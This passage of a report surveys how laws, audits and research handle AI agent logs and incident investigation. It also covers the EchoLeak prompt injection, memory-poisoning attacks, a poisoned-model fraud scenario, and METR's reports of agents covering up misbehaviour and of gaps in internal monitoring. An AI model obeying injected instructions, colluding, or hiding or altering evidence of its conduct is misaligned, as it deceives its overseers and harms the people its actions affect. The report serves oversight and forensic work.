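Two other provisions give officials a little more information. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The requirement covers models that a company has never released, which the EU's incident rules may miss, but the state still receives only a summary of the company's assessment of its records. California also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they disclose information to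 the Attorney General that they reasonably believe reveals a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. An employee who thought colleagues had misread a transcript could use this route. No other route in the act might bring log contents to an official without the company first choosing what to send.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol with a history of its changes, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also required them to keep enough detail about their safety tests for a third party to repeat them. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California has no such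 duty for tests, so New York's may not have survived. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, agrees that the changes brought the two acts closer together but notes some remaining differences. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The remaining retention rule requires developers who redact a document they publish under these acts to keep the full version for five years. It covers the redacted paragraphs of a safety report but not the transcripts its writers used, which developers can delete at any time.

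### What an auditor can see in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its annual independent audit requirement as the main way it goes further than the other two states' laws. Cooley (2026), in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

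The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Because the act requires developers to follow their frameworks, the auditor has to examine the developer's conduct as well as its documents.

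The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which is the closest any of the state acts comes to a right to see agent logs. If a company's framework promises that staff will review every alert raised by the monitor on its internal agents, the auditor could ask for the alerts and the reviews, and could fairly argue that it needs some of the transcripts too. The company would have to show these records if it still had them, but the act does not require it to create or keep them.

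The company may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material. These limits are understandable because transcripts can contain trade secrets and details of security flaws, but they also make a misreading harder to catch. An auditor that cannot take copies away cannot ask an outside specialist for a second reading, and can run its own analysis software on thousands of transcripts only if the company allows it to do so on site.

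An auditor could also do everything the act requires and still leave a misreading uncorrected. In the example, the auditor might find that staff reviewed every alert within a day and report full compliance, even though the staff had misunderstood half of the transcripts, because the auditor is assessing whether the company complied with the act. Cooley is right that an audit verifies more than a published document does, but the auditor checks the review procedure and leaves it to the company to check the reviewers' conclusions.

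The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the act. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework's procedure for identifying incidents, but the act does not require an opinion on whether the company should have reported a particular one. Yet a federal law could replace the Illinois act only if it required audits of both incident reporting and risk assessments.

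The audit report must describe the method and "the nature of the information reviewed". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, so outsiders may learn whether the auditor read any transcripts. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The act's drafters evidently expected officials to hold unredacted reports sometimes, because it exempts those from disclosure, but it gives officials no clear right to them. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. This duty covers only the report, so the logs behind it may no longer exist if a reader doubts its conclusions in 2031.

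### California regulates auditors before it requires audits

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version does not require these audits. In September 2026, the state passed two laws about AI auditors.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework. The scheme is voluntary for developers, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The organisations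 must report each year on their standards and methods, but not on what they found at any company. Their work could matter most in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system, where an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A judge or jury would then weigh an expert's reading of the records, which the act leaves the other side free to dispute.

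The companion law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Each audit report must set out the results with supporting documentation and state any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. This duty to state gaps is the best provision on misreading in the American texts. An auditor who saw reasoning text but no tool definitions would have to say so, and a reader could then treat the report's explanation of the agent's conduct with more caution. Licensed accountants can meet the requirement through their own professional standards, so they may disclose gaps in a different form.

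AB 1405 also requires auditors to file a description of their procedures, including the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency will publish it, with trade secrets removed. An auditor that uses a language model to read transcripts and advertises the model's accuracy would have to explain where the figure comes from. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, far longer than anyone must keep the logs. A ban on copying of the kind Illinois allows would make it hard to keep that documentation.

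The weakness of AB 1405 is that the auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to share it. The state may obtain information if somebody alleges misconduct by the auditor, but outsiders who have never seen the report will struggle to notice any. Gluck told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and regards the two laws as a first step. California currently regulates auditors but does not generally require developers to use them.

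### Federal, Singaporean and Chinese guidance

The US federal government has so far addressed agents mostly through guidance. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST and its centre for AI standards launched in 2026. It also cites a paper by NIST's cybersecurity centre on how organisations should identify agents, verify their identity and control what each agent may do. NIST is not a regulator, and companies can ignore its guidance, but that guidance could still gain some legal force through the states. California and Illinois can each designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules if its requirements are at least roughly as strict.

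Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary too. Bengio and colleagues cite its recommendation that organisations extend identity management to agents so that they can track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator goes further in its 2026 guide on agents, which calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its declared capabilities and its compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee has begun work on a common identity code for agents.

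An identity record can show on whose behalf an agent acted, which logs often do not. A register would give an outsider a name and someone to contact but no information about the action, so the outsider would still depend on that party for the log and probably for the explanation.

### Brokers and employers

Some older rules cover AI agents because they apply to any tool a firm uses. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires US brokers to keep records such as business communications and orders. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or with a time-stamped history of every change and deletion. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

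If a broker's AI agent writes to a client, the firm has to keep the message, and examiners can ask to see it. It is less clear whether the agent's reasoning text or a failed tool call falls into any category of record the rule covers. The rule is strict about tampering with required records, but its categories were written when people made the decisions and examiners could question those people.

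Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The rule covers the data a system uses and produces when it helps make an employment decision, such as whom to hire. For a simple scoring program, that means the application and the score. For a hiring agent, it arguably includes the agent's searches and their results, though an employer could read the rule more narrowly. A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination can seek these records through the court, which puts them in a better position than the AI Act's logging rules do. The applicant then needs a lawyer or an expert who can interpret the records.

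### Are jurisdictions converging?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a minimum requirement that audit trails be automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. They cite four texts: the OECD's AI principles, a governance framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260, advice from China's computer emergency response centre on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Article 12 of the AI Act. The table below checks the wording they quote and adds the American rules.

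| Text | Automatic | Tamper-evident | Comprehensive enough to reconstruct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | No | No | As an aim: records should permit "analysis and inquiry" into outcomes |
| TC260 framework | Not stated | Not stated | Partly: logs of system and user activity |
| Chinese advice on OpenClaw | Not stated | Not stated | Yes in general terms: a "complete" log audit mechanism |
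| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | Partly: events relevant to three purposes |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No | Yes, or tamper-proof | No: listed categories of record |
| California employment rule | No | No | Partly: data used and produced |

None of the four supporting texts mentions all three properties, and none mentions tamper-evidence in the quoted wording. In the same chapter, the examples of tamper-evidence come from companies. IBM proposes tying each of an agent's actions to a cryptographic chain of evidence, and Alibaba Cloud uses tamper-evident logging for its records of agents' credentials. NIST's call for logs that agents cannot alter adds some official support, but it is only guidance. The only binding rule on tampering in the table applies to brokers and predates AI agents.

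The recent American statutes count against the claim even if it is defended as a forecast, on the grounds that "converging" describes a direction and the chapter covers standards bodies as well as legislators. California and Illinois legislated in 2025 and 2026, when agents were already in wide use, and chose published frameworks, incident reports and audits over logs. The chapter's examples from the United States, China and Singapore better support a weaker claim, that governments increasingly expect some record of what an AI system did and want to know whose agent did it.

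None of the three properties guarantees that a log will be read correctly, so the final table includes who has to interpret it. If a text names nobody, the last column gives the party that would have to do so in practice.

| Instrument | Binding? | What is recorded | Who may see it | Who must interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Public: the framework. State: reports and summaries | The developer |
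| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Safety protocols, incident reports | Public: the protocols. State: incident reports | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit report | Auditor: necessary materials. Public and state: the redacted audit report | The developer, then the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Not for developers | Verification organisations' standards and methods | State agency and legislature | The organisation, if a developer hires one; a court, if someone sues |
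| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors, from 2029 | Audit results, supporting documents, gaps in evidence | The audited company; the state in a misconduct inquiry | The auditor |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Agents' identity and permissions | Whoever the organisation allows | The organisation |
| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Agents' identity, behaviour and accountable party | Whoever the organisation allows | The organisation |
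| China's TC260 framework | Guidance | System and user activity | The operator | The operator |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes, for brokers | Business communications, orders and other listed records | SEC and FINRA examiners | The firm, then the examiners |
| California employment rule | Yes, for employers | Data that automated-decision systems use and produce | The employer; the parties in a lawsuit | The employer; in a dispute, both sides' experts |

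## What investigators, deployers and affected people say they need

Most of the laws and standards let the provider decide what a log should contain. Researchers who study incidents have been more willing to list what should be recorded. The list by Ezell and colleagues is the most useful for judging logs, because they began with the possible causes of an incident and worked out which records would help to identify each one.

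### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues borrowed their method from accident research, which works back from the last mistake to the conditions that made it likely. Examples show how their three groups of causes differ:

- System factors stay the same from one run to the next. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
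- Contextual factors vary with the task. A support agent may give a customer generic advice because the order database has temporarily stopped accepting its requests.
- Cognitive errors lie in how the agent handles the task. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, or miss the fact that subscribers pay again every month. The researchers stress that the label does not imply a human-like mind.

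They then mark which records can help with which group. In condensed form:

| Record | In the activity log? | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the scaffolding's components | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning text, responses, actions, timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
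| System documentation, change history, internal files | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, instructions, state and errors | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Exact settings, and access to the model for reruns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reasoning text and actions can help with every group, but a "yes" means only that a record can provide a clue, so a full log may not be enough. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, but it could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. A transcript could have shown the flattery, but nobody could have worked out that explanation from the conversations alone.

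Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, because logs can miss facts that date from before the run. For example, if a shopping agent orders two kettles, the customer may have put one of them in the basket before the run started.

Documentation and tool records don help investigators identify cognitive errors. For those, investigators can read the transcript and, if they have access to the same model, rerun the task. Explanations that blame the agent's own conduct therefore depend heavily on its reasoning text, which the researchers concede does not always reflect the process behind an action. I expect the most misreading here.

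They also say every incident report should include redacted logs, the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a description of each tool. In case an investigator requests more, the company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every scaffolding component, a history of changes, and any instructions the agent received for using a tool. The log in the refund example lacked those tool instructions.

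### What the public record of EchoLeak left open

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Copilot, after researchers reported it, and the public advisories describe what happened. When Ezell and colleagues tried to establish the causes from public information, they got part of the way with each group:

| Group | What they could establish | What remained open |
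|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped confidential data from leaving | How the scaffolding worked and where its limits lay |
| Contextual factors | The attacker placed the instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which emails would trigger the flaw |
| Cognitive errors | Copilot complied with the instructions | Whether it mistook them for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway |

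The right fix depends on whether Copilot identified the instructions as malicious. If it mistook them for a user's request, marking outside text as untrusted might be enough. If it identified them correctly and followed them anyway, marking the text would not help, and Microsoft would have to block the disclosure directly. Outsiders cannot tell which problem the patch addressed, so they cannot judge how much risk remains.

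Even the full log might not show whether Copilot detected the problem with the email, because Copilot could have detected it without mentioning it in the reasoning text. An investigator could mark the email as untrusted, rerun the episode and see whether Copilot still complied. But that test would only be possible if Microsoft had kept the version of Copilot from before the patch.

### Attacks that build up over months

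In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out how to report attacks on agents. They say the framework of Ezell and colleagues is for non-security incidents, even though its case study, EchoLeak, is a security vulnerability. Their list covers several things that framework leaves out.

The most important records are those of the agent's memory. Many agents keep notes between runs, and if an attacker plants a false note, the agent may act on it much later. To trace the attack, an investigator needs to know who wrote the note and when, and when the agent read it, so the researchers want every read and write logged. They warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

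Their list also pairs what the designers allowed with what happened. It covers the tools available and used, the autonomy permitted and exercised, and the agents planned and those that took part. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters a great deal whether a person approved the code before it went live. It also matters whose permissions the agent was using, so the list includes the agent's identity and the full chain of delegation.

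Some logs are hard to read because they are too literal. When an agent operates a website, the log may show only a click on a certain region of the page, while a reader wants to know that the agent clicked the approve button. Computer scientists call this difference the semantic gap. Software can translate the recorded click into a description of the action, but the log then contains an interpretation, and a translation error will look like something the agent did. Keeping the original event beside the translated one would be safer.

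I would replace one item on the list, the authentication tokens that gave the agent access to its tools, with a fingerprint of each token (explained below). Anyone who read the log while a token was still valid could use it, and a fingerprint would be enough to tell the tokens apart.

Pustozerova and colleagues also note that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. An engineer who wants to reproduce an incident needs the complete context and the right versions. A lawyer may care more about proof that nobody altered the record. The researchers add that there may be no single truth about what happened, only different "realities", because incidents involve people as well as agents. That seems too strong, at least for actions. Either a second €90 left the shop's account or it didn't, even if the customer and the shop disagree about whether the payment was fair.

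### Evidence that disappears and evidence out of reach

Two investigators of the same incident can reach different conclusions simply because one has access to more of the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) models the investigation process around these differences in access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and training data. One with grey-box access has the logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the model's internals. One with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and timing.

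They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm uses an agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | Poisoned training examples led to the steering | High |
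| Financial firm | Grey-box | A suspect document in the agent's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | A substitute model shows systematic harmful behaviour, but the cause could lie in the model or its inputs | Low |

The provider has the best evidence, but it may also have to pay for the damage, and nobody else can check its finding without its cooperation. In this case the finding is easier to believe because it counts against the provider. If the provider had blamed the firm's database just as confidently, the firm would have had good reason to want a second opinion. The "high" rating also looks generous, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and give indications rather than proof. They present their process as an initial framework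 that nobody has yet tested across real investigations.

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which means they collect first whatever will disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most stable:

1. the memory of the chips running the model
2. the complete input assembled for the model
3. requests and tool calls in transit
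4. the working memory of the host computer
5. the logs of the service that runs the model
6. the documents the agent can search
7. records of the agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model

An investigator who arrives a week late usually cannot get the first four unless somebody set up recording in advance. These include the complete input the model had when it acted. The weights and training data will probably still exist, but the provider holds them. The party that first suffers the harm therefore often has the least access to the evidence that could explain it.

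In the invented case, the regulator also learns that the provider has updated the model since the incident, so testing the new version may reveal little about the old one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Ezell and colleagues ask for the model version in every incident report, but without attestation an outsider has to trust the provider to report it correctly.

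### METR's proposal for outside investigations

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Its *Updates* page lists the proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, under 28 July 2026. A propensity is a tendency, so investigators have to find out what an agent would do in other situations as well as what it did during the incident.

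The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR wants investigators to find out. This includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether different copies of a model colluded. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would deal with it. METR also wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse under different circumstances.

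Investigators can't answer that last question from any log of the incident. They would need to run the models themselves in similar situations, and they would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and software that searches the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough work, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which would presumably mean training a model again. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

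The proposal is demanding, and METR stands to benefit from it because it already does this kind of work. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments, partly for investigating AI incidents. But the proposal's questions can't be answered without the access it requests, since tracing a cause to training requires examining the training. The investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack was much narrower. According to Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

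Even the descriptive questions require interpretation. METR (2026) assesses agent incidents by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, and by the steps it took to avoid detection. No log field records whether the agent acted knowingly, so someone has to infer it from the transcript, and two careful readers could put the same incident in different places on METR's chart.

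### What each party wants to know

Researchers wrote most of these lists, and few of the parties who would rely on the logs seem to have published their own requirements. US senator Josh Hawley did send OpenAI 16 specific questions about the Hugging Face attack and the company's response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. No insurer appears to have published what it needs from an agent's log, so the insurer row of the table is an inference.

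| Party | What it wants to know | What would help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | What happened, whether the company met its duties, whether it could happen again | Complete logs, change history, the version involved | The AI Act's duties; questions to companies after incidents |
| Deployer | Which part failed, and whether it is safe to switch the agent back on | Its own logs, tool records, the provider's findings | The financial firm in Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
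| Harmed person | Whether an agent was involved, whose it was, how to put things right | An identifier, the entries about their case, someone to contact | Inferred from Chan and colleagues |
| Court | Who caused the harm, and whether it can rely on the evidence | Proof of integrity, a record of who handled the evidence, a clear method | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
| Insurer | Whether the policy covers the loss, whether the customer took the promised precautions, how often such losses occur | Logs of the incident, records of safeguards, figures from many incidents | Inference only |
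| Developer | What to fix | Transcripts, reruns, training records | Ezell and colleagues |

A developer needs to know why an agent misbehaved before it can choose a fix. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a simple text filter. A model that deliberately subverts its controls will find a way around the filter, so the developer will need something stronger and more expensive. If the agent was only confused, the expensive measure may be a waste.

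A best guess about a cause is less useful to a court if no one can defend it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a report needs to withstand challenge: a sound method, a documented chain of custody (who handled the evidence, and how), an explanation that non-specialists can follow, and an honest account of the uncertainty. The firm in their invented case grades each claim in its report separately. This helps because a log can make it nearly certain that a payment was made but still leave a lot of doubt about why.

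None of these lists comes from a survey of people harmed by agents. Chan and colleagues do propose agent identifiers, which would show the other party in a transaction that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. For someone with a strange charge on a bank statement, this may be more useful than a long log of tool calls. But an identifier would not explain what the agent did, and neither would an entry in the register that China's internet regulator has proposed.

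Sometimes only the affected person can notice the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that when harm is spread thinly over many people, providers may be unable to detect it and have to rely on reports from those affected. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may well include engineers, so the figure does not measure how many incidents customers caught, but it does show that automated monitoring misses a lot.

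Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires applicants over several years. Each rejection could look reasonable in its own log even if thousands of them together showed a bias. To show that bias, a rejected applicant would need other applicants' records, which privacy law protects.

Regulators and courts may also need documents that no agent produces. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve the approvals, risk assessments and escalation procedures around a system. For the refund agent, these documents could show that a manager knew the €100 limit was ambiguous and approved it anyway, a decision that might not appear even in a complete and accurate agent log.

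### A hash chain with three entries

Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a hash chain. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the same input always gives the same fingerprint. For each log entry e_i, the software calculates

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

so each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it, and through that on every earlier entry.

Suppose a shop's log records three refunds, of €90, €90 and €15. As a toy version of H, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new amount and keep the last three digits, starting from zero. An employee later changes the second refund to €9:

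| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 090 | 90 | 090 |
| 2 | 90 | 880 | 9 | 799 |
| 3 | 15 | 295 | 15 | 784 |

If the employee changes only the amount, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 799 instead of the logged 880, which exposes the edit. But an employee who controls the whole log can also replace the later fingerprints, so that the log is consistent again. An auditor or someone else outside the shop can catch this only if they already hold the original final fingerprint, 295.

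(The toy function is easy to cheat. By also changing the third refund to €526, the employee would make the chain end in 295 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that gives the same one.)

The auditor's copy protects only the entries that came before it. If the shop sends a fingerprint every midnight, someone can rewrite Tuesday's entries until the end of Tuesday. Sending one every minute would shorten that window, and the fingerprints need not reveal the log's contents. Because a very short entry, such as an amount, is easy to guess from its fingerprint, the software should mix in a secret random number.

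The chain cannot show that an entry was true. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that some of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and a chain built over a spoofed transcript would pass every check. The chain also cannot show that the log is complete, because a refund that was never logged leaves no gap in the fingerprints. Comparing the log with one that someone else keeps is a better check for omissions. The payment company's records would contain all three refunds, whatever the shop's agent logged.

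These limits matter more for agents, because the system under investigation may be able to access its own log. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that never shows up in it. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it described a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. At a minimum, an agent should not have permission to write directly to its log, and the software that writes the log should run somewhere the agent can't access.

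### Privacy, secrecy, cost and zero retention

A complete log of an office assistant could contain its user's entire inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI agent. EU data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than is necessary for the purpose. This is a serious objection to complete logging, because investigators cannot know in advance which data they will need.

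Ezell and colleagues propose redacting logs before they go into an incident report. This protects people, but it can also remove evidence of what caused the incident. In EchoLeak, the malicious instructions were in an email, so redacting all private correspondence would have removed them. Redaction therefore works best on the copy that leaves the company, with the original kept intact for investigators who have a reason to see it. Replacing names with codes is not a complete solution either. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that can reverse it.

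Pustozerova and colleagues would have published reports use standard categories instead of free narrative, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents. A rare combination of narrow categories could identify the company or person involved. But broad categories hide the details that explain an incident, so these reports would be better for counting incidents than for learning from them.

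Privacy law may also oblige a company to delete a log entry. The company can do this without breaking a hash chain if the software chains a fingerprint of each entry, mixed with its own random number, instead of the entry itself. The company then deletes the entry and its random number but keeps the fingerprint. An investigator can still verify the rest of the chain and will see that an entry is missing, but not what it contained.

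Companies also worry about trade secrets, since system prompts, scaffolding and training methods can be valuable to competitors. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how a rival could attack a company's agent to trigger a mandatory report that exposes confidential information. They propose separating the evidence a company must keep from the information it must disclose, and varying disclosure according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could work with the model on the company's premises or through a restricted interface.

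Tiered access of this kind seems the best available compromise, but it leaves few people able to catch a misreading. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the regulators who see confidential evidence may lack the expertise to analyse it, and they recommend partial public release or regular reports on trends. Neither would let an outside specialist check the explanation of a particular incident. The regulator would need to be able to bring the specialist in under the same confidentiality rules.

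Storage cost is a good reason to be selective about screenshots, but hardly a reason to discard the arguments of a payment call. An unchanged system prompt doesn't have to be saved again for every run. Pustozerova and colleagues would record a version number for material that rarely changes, and keep a full copy only where no version number exists or the agent itself can edit the material. Long runs with many tools and screenshots will still take up space, and the researchers regard efficient storage as an open problem.

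Zero-retention contracts are a harder problem. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible if the model's provider has stored nothing. They suggest that strict rules on which customers qualify could at least reduce misuse. But such rules do little about accidents and attacks. For example, a reputable hospital is unlikely to misuse its agent, but an attacker can mislead that agent with a malicious email as easily as any other customer's.

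The customer could keep its own log, since the contract binds only the provider. This log would preserve the prompts, tool calls and results, but not the full reasoning text if the provider shows customers only a summary. The arrangement might suit a hospital that wants to control its patients' data. However, the customer alone would hold evidence that might count against it. A fingerprint of the log held by a third party would make later edits detectable, but not omissions from the original log.

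How long to keep logs depends partly on risk. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company extends when an incident needs further investigation. Anthropic already did something similar in 2025, when it extended its 30-day default to up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. This approach only works if somebody notices the problem before the default period ends. An attack through an agent's memory, or a bias spread over thousands of job applications, may go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days.

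So the researchers also suggest storing logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or views weapon-related content. An agent that pays refunds would probably belong on that list because, although the amounts are small, the shop might not spot the split payments until it does its annual accounts.

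## What mandatory recorders achieved in aviation, driverless cars and financial markets

Most proposals for agent logs have not been seriously tested. Airlines, driverless-car companies and stock exchanges have had to keep detailed records for years, and investigators have used them to explain accidents, with varying success.

### Aviation: good recorders and room for disagreement

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine settings and the positions of the controls, usually for at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio traffic and background sounds such as alarms. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours and record over anything older.

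In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the cockpit recording of the event was overwritten because nobody switched off the recorder in time after landing. Investigators still found that four bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and a photograph from Boeing's factory helped to show that workers had refitted the panel without them. Neither the cockpit voice recorder nor the flight data recorder could have captured that. The investigators' power to demand records from the manufacturer as well as the airline helped them find the cause.

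The international rules for aircraft accident investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) sets out the annex's main principles. An investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Courts can still decide who was at fault, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

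Annex 13 also bars the state running an investigation from releasing witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes, unless its competent authority decides that disclosure outweighs the damage to this and future investigations. ICAO says that protecting safety information helps keep it available, since people may stop providing it if they expect it to be used against them. It adds that the protection should not obstruct the courts. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, complains that Annex 13 never defines "cockpit voice recordings", so each state decides which recordings it has to protect.

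Under the rules, investigators send a draft report to the other states most closely involved, such as those of the airline and the manufacturer, in case the investigators are wrong. According to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023), if one of these states objects, the investigators must either amend the report or attach the comments. Attached comments let readers see where the experts disagreed, which they could not do with the incident reports that AI developers file in California.

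Experts can disagree a lot even when both recorders are intact. EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. US investigators concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault in the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. On the voice recording, the officer repeats an Arabic phrase that roughly means "I rely on God". Some listeners took this as a sign of suicide, while others heard what a frightened man would say in an emergency.

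An independent authority also has to publish complete reports promptly. IFALPA warned in April 2026 that delayed, incomplete or unpublished reports deprive the industry of safety lessons, so other airlines may learn nothing from an accident even if the state has excellent recorders.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. California law requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's cameras recorded continuously, so they also captured the dragging afterward.

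Cruise hired the engineering consultants Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent reconstructed the collision to a fraction of a second:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
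| −0.25 | The taxi's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, later reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts, because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is out of step with the others and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop |

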